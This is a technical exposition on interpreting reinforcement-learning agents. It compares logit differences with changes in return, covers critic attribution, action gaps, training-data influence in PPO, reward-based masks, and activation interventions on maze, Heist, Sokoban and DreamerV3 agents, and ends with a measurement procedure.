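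A feature can help the agent while lowering the predicted return. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the return, since it rules out two of the four codes. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

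These calculations are exact, which limits them to small problems. The largest is a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, where the 16 features form 65,536 subsets. An agent that sees images would need approximations for the subsets and for the behaviour with missing features.

### Attribution to the critic

An actor-critic agent already predicts its return, and researchers can explain that prediction without playing extra episodes. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent has to get past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin, which is its only reward. The critic's output therefore roughly estimates the agent's chance of success.

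A method called *integrated gradients* splits this output among the activations of a hidden layer. With $h$ for the activations and $G$ for the part of the critic that follows them, activation $i$ gets

$$h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial h_i}(\alpha h)\, d\alpha.$$

The calculation scales all the activations up together from zero and adds up each one's effect along the way to get its share. The shares sum to $G(h) - G(0)$ even if the later layers are nonlinear, so nonlinearity doesn't limit this method as it limits exact logit attribution. A visible coin usually gets a positive share and a buzzsaw a negative one.

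This can explain errors in the critic's forecast. For one CoinRun agent, the forecast rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. At another point, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the agent's crouching figure looked like a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's actions, so explaining these errors doesn't show why the agent acted as it did.

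Findings about the critic can still be relevant to behaviour, because the actor and the critic often share most of their layers. In the same CoinRun network, attribution to the critic identified a direction in a hidden layer that represents buzzsaws. Removing this direction raised the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 percent and hardly changed its other failures. The evidence for this effect on behaviour comes from the intervention, since the attribution only indicated where to intervene.

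In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues object that attribution to a value function explains a predictor rather than the agent's performance. In one of their examples, a gridworld where the best move is always north, the Q-value of going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. In a lower square, the y coordinate gets a credit of -0.5 because knowing it lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8. But the agent goes north whatever it observes, so its return from that square is 8 with or without the coordinate.

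In the other example, an agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, who has two marks in a row and will win unless the agent blocks the third square. An agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every state and no square gets any credit. When Beechey and colleagues explain the outcome instead, the opponent's two marks get the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

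A state value also has no separate entry for each action. If a coin comes into view and raises the CoinRun critic's output, we can't tell from the output alone whether jumping has become better than running. Splitting the output into contributions may not show what drives the prediction either. In tests of *reward-lens* on two reward models, which are also predictors, the components' contributions to the score did not predict the effects of patching them (the average rank correlations were -0.26 and -0.03).

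### The action gap and the advantage

The difference between two actions' Q-values is how much expected return the agent loses by choosing the worse one, in units of reward. The *action gap* is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the second best. In the maze, it is 0.86 - 0.84 = 0.02, so turning right instead of left at the junction lowers expected return by 0.02. The two actions' advantages differ by the same amount, because the state value cancels.

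The gap measures the cost of departing from the policy once. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate this with an agent that can eat cake at every step. Eating earns a reward of 1 but has a 50 percent chance of moving the agent to a bad state for good. Abstaining earns nothing. The numbers are such that abstaining has a Q-value of 0, and eating once and then abstaining forever has a Q-value of $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The action gap is therefore $\varepsilon$. An agent that eats whenever it can has an expected return of

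$$\frac{-\varepsilon}{1 - \gamma/2},$$

which is almost twice as bad when the discount factor is 0.99.

If the estimated Q-values are off by slightly more than $\varepsilon$, a greedy agent will eat the cake every time. To make such mistakes less likely, Bellemare and colleagues change Q-learning's training rule. When an action leaves the state unchanged, the new rule computes its value as if the agent will repeat it. Abstaining remains the best action, but the gap grows to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma/2)$. Agents trained with a rule of this kind did significantly better on Atari games than the original DQN. But the difference between two outputs of such a network no longer estimates how much return the agent would lose by departing once from the best policy, so an analyst has to know the training rule to interpret it.

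A policy network doesn't output Q-values, and neither does a critic that estimates only state values. One way to estimate them is to run many episodes from the same state for each action, forcing that action first, and average the returns. If each episode ends with a return of 0 or 1 at about even odds, measuring a gap of 0.02 between two actions with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 5,000 episodes per action, while computing the logit difference takes one run of the network.

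The gap also shrinks when the agent makes decisions more often. A robot that chooses a direction once a second and goes the wrong way loses about two seconds, one going out and one coming back. If it chooses a hundred times a second, a single wrong choice costs only about 0.02 seconds. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the general relation for time steps of length $h$:

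$$Q_h(s,a) - V(s) = c(s,a)\,h + o(h),$$

where $c(s,a)$ does not depend on $h$ and $o(h)$ stands for terms that vanish faster than $h$. All Q-values in a state therefore approach the state value, and the gaps between them approach zero. Estimation errors don't have to shrink with them, which is why ordinary Q-learning often does badly at high decision frequencies.

The usual remedy is to learn the advantage divided by the time step $h$, which does not vanish as $h$ shrinks. Wiltzer and colleagues also prove that the distributions of returns after different actions become indistinguishable as $h$ shrinks, but in some environments the distance between them shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{h}$. In those environments, making the steps a hundred times shorter makes the difference in average return a hundred times smaller, but the distance between the distributions only about ten times smaller.

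Whether the logit difference shrinks too depends on the training. If the policy is optimal for a fixed entropy bonus per step, the logit difference is proportional to the difference in Q-values and shrinks with it. Without an entropy bonus, long training can produce a large logit difference even when a single choice hardly affects the return, so a small action gap does not by itself show that the agent is undecided.

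### Which experience shaped the choice

Most of these comparisons change both the method and the quantity it explains. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to two quantities, one about a choice and one about return. The method is *data attribution*, which traces a trained model's behaviour back to its training data. They use it to ask which of an agent's recent experiences affected each quantity.

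They study PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and training on it. Each record in the batch contains a state, the action taken, the reward and an estimate of the advantage, among other things. The influence of record $i$ on a target quantity $f$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, i),$$

where $\theta_j$ are the network's weights at update $j$, $L$ is the PPO objective for that record, and the sum covers the updates that used the record. If the influence is positive, training on the record pushed $f$ up. The two targets are

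$$f_{\text{action}} = \log \pi(a \mid s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{return}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat{A}(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

The action target concerns one action in one state. The return target, in which $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage, averages over the states and actions in the batch. It is a surrogate for the return and rises when better-than-average actions become more probable.

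Hu and colleagues used the action target to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those where the car had slowed down with a positive advantage or done something else with a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, with the car close behind another vehicle. Towards the end, most records had almost no influence and there was no longer a clear pattern.

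Hu and colleagues used the return target to diagnose what holds learning back. In two navigation tasks, the most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. In one task, for example, the agent moved away from the goal but the estimate was positive. In the other, they checked the estimates by playing many episodes from the same states and found that the harmful records often had an estimate with the wrong sign and a large error.

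Removing harmful records before each round of training reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20 to 67 percent, depending on the task. Removing random records made training worse. These results support the return target as a guide to performance, although the target relies on the same advantage estimates that were wrong in the harmful records. Hu and colleagues argue that the errors matter less when the target averages over the whole batch.

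The action target is closely related to the logit difference. Differentiating the log probability gives

$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla z_a - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, \nabla z_b = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, \nabla (z_a - z_b),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of an action's log probability is thus an average of the gradients of its logit differences, weighted by the probability of each rival. (The target action's own term is zero.) At the junction, a record's influence on the log probability of left is 0.26 times its influence on left minus right, plus 0.04 times its influence on left minus forward.

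This average can hide opposite effects. A record with an influence of 1 on left minus right and -4 on left minus forward has an influence of about 0.1 on the log probability of left. The rivals' weights also add up to $1 - \pi(a \mid s)$, so every influence approaches zero as the action becomes certain, even if the logit differences are still changing. This may partly explain why influence faded late in training. Using a logit difference as the target would avoid both problems, but it would require choosing a rival.

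The return target also reduces to logit differences. With exact advantages and the policy that collected the batch, the contribution of one state to its gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, A(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \sum_{a<b} \pi(a)\,\pi(b)\,\bigl[Q(a) - Q(b)\bigr]\, \nabla (z_a - z_b),$$

where the sum on the right covers each pair of actions once. A pair counts for more if the agent often takes both actions and if they differ in value. For the log probability of left, the comparison with right counts about seven times as much as the comparison with forward. For the return, the two count about equally, because going forward is rare but costs about seven times as much as going right. The two targets can therefore rank the same records differently even within a single state.

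### Beyond one round of training

Hu and colleagues measure a record's influence within one round of training. But a record that changes the policy also changes what the agent does next, and therefore what it learns from later. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a score doesn't measure how training would have gone without the record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define influence by that counterfactual. They remove one use of a record, repeat the rest of training, including the collection of new data, and measure the change in the target. Doing this for every record would be far too expensive, so they estimate how the initial change in the weights spreads through later updates:

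$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \left(I - \frac{\eta}{b} H\right)\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{round}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights before an update, $\Delta_{\text{round}}$ is the change when the round began, $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of records in the update, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of their total loss. The term with $H$ accounts for the effect through optimisation, and the term with $B$ accounts for the effect through the new data that the changed policy collects.

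Some records that look harmful in the short term turn out to be useful, such as records of actions that stabilised the craft in a game about landing a spacecraft. Liu and colleagues also found that the one-round method tends to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

The estimates were checked by retraining simulated robots without subsets of the records and comparing the actual effects of leaving out those records with the predicted effects. The table gives the rank correlations for two rounds of training.

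| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| One-round gradient method | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimisation term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The changed data collection adds almost nothing here, though Liu and colleagues caution that this may not hold in every setting. Even the best correlations are low, so a single record's score is weak evidence about its effect. The scores are still useful for filtering. Across six tasks, removing the worst-scoring records reduced the data needed to match ordinary PPO by 42.8 percent on average, although filtering took more computing time in two of them.

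These experiments use only return as the target. The formula would work equally well for a log probability or a logit difference, but it is still untested whether the experiences that shape a particular choice also look different over several rounds.

### Does explaining an agent require reward?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to explaining actions without reference to reward. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that methods that look for the parts of an observation that reproduce an agent's action explain a neural network, not a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent was rewarded for results during training, not given correct actions to copy. A car that avoids a collision earns the same reward whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15, so an explanation of why it steered by exactly 0.12 may include irrelevant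 details.

Their alternative trains a mask over the observation so that the agent earns the same reward with the masked observation as with the full one. A penalty keeps the mask small. Because the reward is not a differentiable function of the action, they train the mask by reinforcement learning. The basic version matches only the next step's reward, and an extended version matches the discounted rewards of several steps.

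They compared the two approaches on a car that drives in the simulator Duckietown, where the lane has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. Masks trained to reproduce the car's actions highlighted all three lines. Masks trained to preserve its reward highlighted mostly the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time:

- Without the yellow line, the car's return stayed about the same.
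- Without the left white line, it fell slightly.
- Without the right white line, it fell sharply.

This is good evidence that the right line matters most for performance in this task, but it does not show that the network ignores the yellow line. In a further test, masked pictures reproduced the original actions less closely when the road had no yellow line and more closely when it had extra ones. Yang and colleagues call the attention to these lines a kind of overfitting. But if the yellow line helps determine the exact steering angle, an explanation of that angle should include it.

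Reward masks and action masks preserved the agent's score about equally well on Atari games. Agents that saw only the masked pictures scored 2,802 with reward masks and 2,755 with action masks in Enduro, and 738 and 740 in Space Invaders. The disagreement over the yellow line therefore does not mean that action masks generally miss what an agent needs.

The objection about 0.12 and 0.15 depends partly on which rival action is chosen for comparison. Someone who wants to know why the car avoided the collision can compare all the steering angles that avoid it with all those that don't. The difference between 0.12 and 0.15 then no longer matters, and the explanation is still about the car's behaviour.

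Yang and colleagues also describe two agents that see the same picture and both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid one. Action matching would give them the same explanation although their rewards differ. If their networks are different, they may compute the action in different ways, and an analysis of their logits could reveal this. If the networks are identical, they compute the action from that picture in the same way, and the reward can only explain why training produced such a network.

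A flawed agent's choices need explaining too. If a car steers by a billboard beside the road, a mask that preserves its reward may leave out the billboard if another cue also keeps the car in its lane. Someone who plans to use the car in another town needs to know that it steers by the billboard. The quiet moves that Leela plays in forgotten puzzles also have causes inside the network, even though better moves are available. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and suggest using both approaches.

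### Four cases

Measuring both the logit difference and the return before and after a change gives four possible combinations. The examples below use the car with the two road signs, the maze from the beginning, and the gridworld agent that always goes north. The car is the version that reads only the arrow and guesses without it, and the gridworld agent is assumed to have the same logits in every square.

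| Change | Logit difference | Expected return | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the arrow at the second junction | Changes | Changes | The arrow guides the turn, and a wrong turn is costly. |
| Hide the arrow at the first junction | Changes | Same | The arrow guides the turn, but both routes are equally good. |
| Move the exit of the maze while it is out of the agent's sight | Same | Changes | The network receives the same input, so the explanation for the lost return lies in the maze. |
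| Hide the y coordinate from the agent that always goes north | Same | Same | The coordinate affects only a prediction of the return. |

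## From one decision to behaviour over an episode

A logit difference measures the policy's preference in one state, but an agent that crosses a maze in 40 steps computes 40 sets of logits, and an intervention on its network usually shifts all of them. To predict how the intervention changes the agent's route, an analyst needs to know which states the agent reaches, how it turns logits into actions there, and how much each choice affects the return.

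### Which states to measure

According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, MemoryDT, the gridworld model that has to remember a key or a ball, follows a fixed routine of walking to the end of the corridor, turning towards one of the two objects and walking on. Its only real choice between left and right is at the end of the corridor. If the user makes it turn the way it did not prefer, it still walks forward afterwards.

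Suppose an intervention shifts the left-right logit difference by 5.0 at the turn, where the agent chooses between the objects, and by 0.2 at each of the episode's five other steps. The average shift over the whole episode is 1.0. Reporting the shift at the turn as the intervention's general effect on the agent would overstate that effect fivefold.

The exception to this routine is the near tie from the patching experiments, where the instruction is a key and the key is on the left. If the model always takes its most probable action, it turns right twice, sees the instruction again, turns right once more and collects the reward. Three right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn. An analyst who read the logit for right as a preference for the ball would have wrongly predicted failure, because the first action alone doesn't identify the destination.

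Mini and colleagues selected states more systematically for their maze-solving network. During training, a piece of cheese always lay in the top-right five-by-five corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the corner anyway. A *decision square* is the square where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one decision square.

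Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the usual corner. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. The discarded mazes are probably easier, so the agent's success rate in mazes generally is likely higher. If it reached the cheese in 95 percent of the discarded mazes, for example, its overall rate would be 82.6 percent.

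The selection also matters when measuring an intervention. Eleven channels in the network track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze, where the cheese was either in the same place or somewhere else.

| Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action changes at a decision square (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
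| Average change in action probabilities over all open squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |

The contrast between the columns is much sharper at decision squares, although the two rows use different measures and their sizes are not directly comparable. Most open squares involve no choice between the cheese and the corner, so averaging over them dilutes the effect. Mini and colleagues note that such an average could result from many small changes or a few decisive ones.

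A recurrent agent's logits depend on its memory as well as the current observation, so testing it on isolated observations isn't enough. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the test data must consist of coherent trajectories that the agent could experience.

### Finding the decisions that matter

In a maze, we can identify the decision squares from the layout. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for tasks where the important states are less obvious. The method runs many episodes, replacing the policy's action in randomly selected states with a simple default, usually "repeat the previous action". Each episode counts as a success or a failure, for instance by whether its reward exceeds a threshold. A state ranks high if episodes tend to succeed when the policy acts there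 and fail when the default is used instead.

Researchers tested the ranking with simplified policies that use the trained policy only in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. In gridworlds, a pole-balancing task and Atari games, these policies performed about as well as the originals or slightly worse, often while using the default in 90 percent of states. Ranking states by how often the agent visits them did not work. In the balancing task, the pole is usually near the centre, but the decisions matter most when it is about to fall.

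A large logit difference doesn't make a decision important in this sense. Halfway down a corridor, the logit for moving forward may be 8 higher than any other, but if the default is to repeat the previous action, the agent would move forward anyway. With a random action as the default, the same state could rank much higher. Some decisions matter only in combination, so *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) ranks groups of decisions instead of single ones.

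### Thresholds and degrees

As in the example of the blurred ghost, a greedy agent changes its action only when the target's logit lead over its strongest rival crosses zero, while a sampled agent's action probabilities change gradually. Near zero, the greedy agent is more sensitive. If the lead falls from 0.1 to -0.1, it switches every time, but with two actions, a sampled agent's probability of taking the target falls only from 0.525 to 0.475.

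Small changes in probability compound over an episode. Suppose a route takes 20 steps, each with two possible actions, and the right action's logit is always 6.0 higher than the other's. An agent that samples its actions follows the route without a mistake 95 percent of the time. Halving the difference to 3.0 at every step reduces this to 38 percent, although the probability of the right action at each step falls by less than 0.05. A greedy agent completes the route every time in both cases.

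An agent that samples its actions from a softmax can be treated as a greedy agent with noisy logits. One way to sample from a softmax is to add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and take the action with the highest total. A shift in the logit difference between two actions changes the agent's choice on visits where the noise had left their totals close together.

Counting how often the greedy action flips therefore depends on how many near ties there are among the states. It also needs a baseline, because flips can be common without any change in performance. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured them during the training of Q-networks on Atari games. The measure is the probability that an update moves from some actions to others:

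$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|.$$

For greedy policies, $W$ is 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over states is the share of states where the action changes. In a typical run of DQN, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10 percent of states. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 percent of states.

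Narrow gaps between Q-values partly explain why a training update flips greedy actions. A training rule that widens the action gap substantially reduced the flips. Duplicate actions explain little, since most flips were not between equivalent actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes similar changes in policy networks, again in states outside the batch used for the update. An intervention that flips 5 percent of greedy actions may therefore change behaviour no more than one ordinary training step does.

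### From a logit shift to a change in return

The policy-gradient formula from the discussion of training also shows how sensitive a trained agent's return is to changes in its logits. Mei and colleagues' version uses $d(s)$, the share of time spent in state $s$. Dividing $d(s)$ by $1-\gamma$ gives $N(s)$, the expected number of discounted visits to that state per episode. For example, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a share of 0.001 corresponds to 0.1 discounted visits.

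Take a state with two actions, where the target has probability $p$. Its advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \left[p\,Q(s,a) + (1-p)\,Q(s,b)\right] = (1-p)\left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\right].$$

A small shift $x$ in the logit difference therefore changes the expected return by approximately

$$N(s)\; p\,(1-p)\, \left[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\right] x.$$

The factor $p(1-p)\,x$ is the share of visits on which the shift changes the sampled action, and the Q-value difference is how much each of those changes adds to expected return. With 0.1 visits and a Q-value difference of 1, the slope is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 per logit at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9975$, where the target leads by about 6 logits, the slope is 0.1 × 0.0025 × 1 = 0.00025 per logit, so the same small shift has a hundredth of the effect on return that it has at $p = 0.5$.

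This is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate for large shifts. If the agent reaches the state at most once per episode and nothing else changes, the exact effect is $N(s)$ times the change in probability times the Q-value difference.

| Probability of the target before | Shift in logit difference | Estimated change in return | Exact change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -1 | -0.025 | -0.023 |
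| 0.5 | -6 | -0.15 | -0.050 |
| 0.9975 | -1 | -0.00025 | -0.00043 |
| 0.9975 | -6 | -0.0015 | -0.050 |

A shift of -6 lowers the return by about 0.05 in both states, but the estimate is three times too high in one and more than thirty times too low in the other. Ablating an important component can easily cause a shift of that size. For a greedy agent, $p(1-p)$ is zero on either side of the threshold, so the estimated effect is zero, but the return falls by the full 0.1 when the action flips.

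An intervention inside a network shifts the logit differences in many states at once. If the shifts are small, their effects on return add up, with each shift weighted by $N(s)\,p(1-p)$ times the Q-value difference. An average over decision squares instead weights the selected squares equally and ignores the rest. This is a reasonable shortcut if the agent is nearly certain of its action everywhere else. It is unreliable if there is a cliff beside the corridor, because a rare mistake there could reduce return more than a wrong turn would.

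### Redirecting agents in mazes

Mini and colleagues also tested whether they could send the maze agent to a place they chose. They set just one of the 32,768 activations in the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a target square. The agent often went towards the target and ignored the cheese.

To score such interventions, they took the direct route from the start to the target and computed the geometric mean of the action probabilities along it:

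$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

These tests used mazes with the cheese removed. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, changing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all targets, and changing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese.

The score covers a whole route, so it is more informative about navigation than a logit difference at one square. For instance, targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach, and a measurement at the start might not show this. But the score comes from probabilities along a prescribed route, so it does not measure how often the agent arrives. Over 20 steps, a score of 0.647 means the agent follows the direct route about once in 6,000 attempts, though it may still arrive after a detour. The geometric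 mean can also stay high despite one bad junction. If the agent takes the right action with probability 0.99 at 19 steps and 0.01 at the other, the score is 0.79, even though the agent nearly always goes the wrong way at that step.

An agent with several goals allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can record which goal it reaches first. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that protect a gem. In a cross-shaped test maze without locks, the three keys and the gem each lay in a different arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. One trained agent still took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of its convolutional layers made it take the green key first in 94 percent of episodes. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 percent.

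At the centre of the cross, a logit difference would show the agent's preference shifting from one arm to another, but not whether the agent was seeking the object in that arm or just heading in that direction. Episodes with the objects in shuffled positions can distinguish the two. When experimenters set activations to zero in the region of one arm, the agent avoided that arm whichever object it contained, so this intervention acted on places rather than objects. Whole episodes also showed that the agent more often collected nothing when the added or subtracted constant was very large. The difference between the left and right logits can miss this failure, because it can be the same for an agent that has been redirected and one that can no longer navigate properly.

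### A plan that lasts for many moves

The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied carries its plan from one move to the next in 59 *path channels*, whose activations mark where boxes and the agent will move later. Eight of the other 37 channels represent the next action.

The first test concerns a single move. In 10,000 recorded moves, a group of channels was edited to make the agent take a chosen alternative action. This worked 99.7 percent of the time for the next-action channels closest to the output and 88.1 percent of the time for the channels for box and agent movements. The next-action channels matter most by this measure, which is close to checking whether the logit difference crosses zero.

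In the second test, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on whole puzzles. At every step, they deleted what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the observation.

| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
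| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The order is now reversed, and the middle row shows that the number of channels doesn't explain the reversal. The agent still needs the next-action channels to move sensibly, but the network can recompute them at each step, whereas it needs the path channels to keep a plan. An attribution of the logit difference that stopped at the next-action channels could explain every move and still leave out the plan that connects them.

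The agent learned on 10-by-10 grids and can solve zig-zag puzzles of up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger grids the activations fade as the plan gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag puzzles of up to 25 by 25. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, although their account covers only one architecture and one game.

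### A small part that does the whole task

Episodes can also be used to test whether a small part of a network is enough for the task. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) used gradients to search for the subnetworks that store and use memory in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Some of these subnetworks kept full task performance with as little as 0.16 percent of the original parameters. Edits that used the subnetworks to change the agent's behaviour succeeded 90 percent of the time on average.

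Success over full episodes would be stronger evidence that a subnetwork is sufficient than matching the full network's logit differences on recorded states. In a full episode, the subnetwork's actions affect which states it reaches, so one small mistake may lead to a state that the recordings do not contain, where it may make worse mistakes.

A subnetwork with full performance may still work differently from the complete agent. It might take different actions that earn the same reward, which comparing their logits would reveal. Sobotka also found that applying the subnetworks' masks to insufficiently trained versions of the agent improved them. Choosing which parameters to keep can therefore add ability that a network did not show before, so a subnetwork's score partly reflects the search that selected it.

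Other edits to DreamerV3 have had much less lasting effect. *RolloutFaith* (2026) compares runs with and without an internal edit in Crafter, a survival game. For all eleven editing methods, the 95 percent interval for the effect eight steps later includes zero. The score measures the content of the predicted future rather than success at a task, so this doesn't contradict Sobotka's result. It shows why an experimenter should check an edit again several steps later.

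### Measuring both

The following procedure combines the measurements for an intervention on an agent with discrete actions:

1. Run the unmodified agent for many episodes and save the states it reaches, with their histories if it has memory. Choose the decision states by a rule that does not depend on the intervention's effect, and record what share of all visits they make up.
2. In each saved state, compute the logit difference between the target and a fixed rival, with and without the intervention. Also compute the log odds against the rest, in case a third action takes over. Report the decision states and the full set separately.
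3. Count how often the greedy action flips and, for a sampled agent, how much probability moves between actions. Repeat this with a control, such as ablating random components of the same size.
4. Run new episodes with and without the intervention, using matched random seeds. Report the average difference in return, its uncertainty, and where the agent ended up.

With matched seeds, both versions start in the same maze and meet the same chance events. If the agent samples its actions, it should also receive the same Gumbel noise at each step, so that its action changes only when the intervention has shifted the logits far enough. The program should draw the environment's randomness and the action noise from separate streams. Otherwise, an extra random draw in one run can cause all later draws to differ between the runs.

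Matching can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose each episode ends with a return of 0 or 1 at about even odds. With 1,000 separate episodes per version, the standard error of the difference in mean return is 0.022. If matching gives the paired returns a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.007. Reaching that without matching would take about 10,000 episodes per version. The benefit shrinks if the paired runs soon diverge.

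Even a standard error of 0.007 is too large to detect some effects. In the earlier calculation, a shift of -1 in the logit difference at $p = 0.9975$ lowered the return by only 0.00043. If an experimenter finds such a shift, no flips and a change in return of -0.002 ± 0.007, the intervention has weakened the preference without detectably lowering the return. The return could still fall detectably if the agent visited that state more often, or if a second intervention removed the rest of the preferred action's lead.
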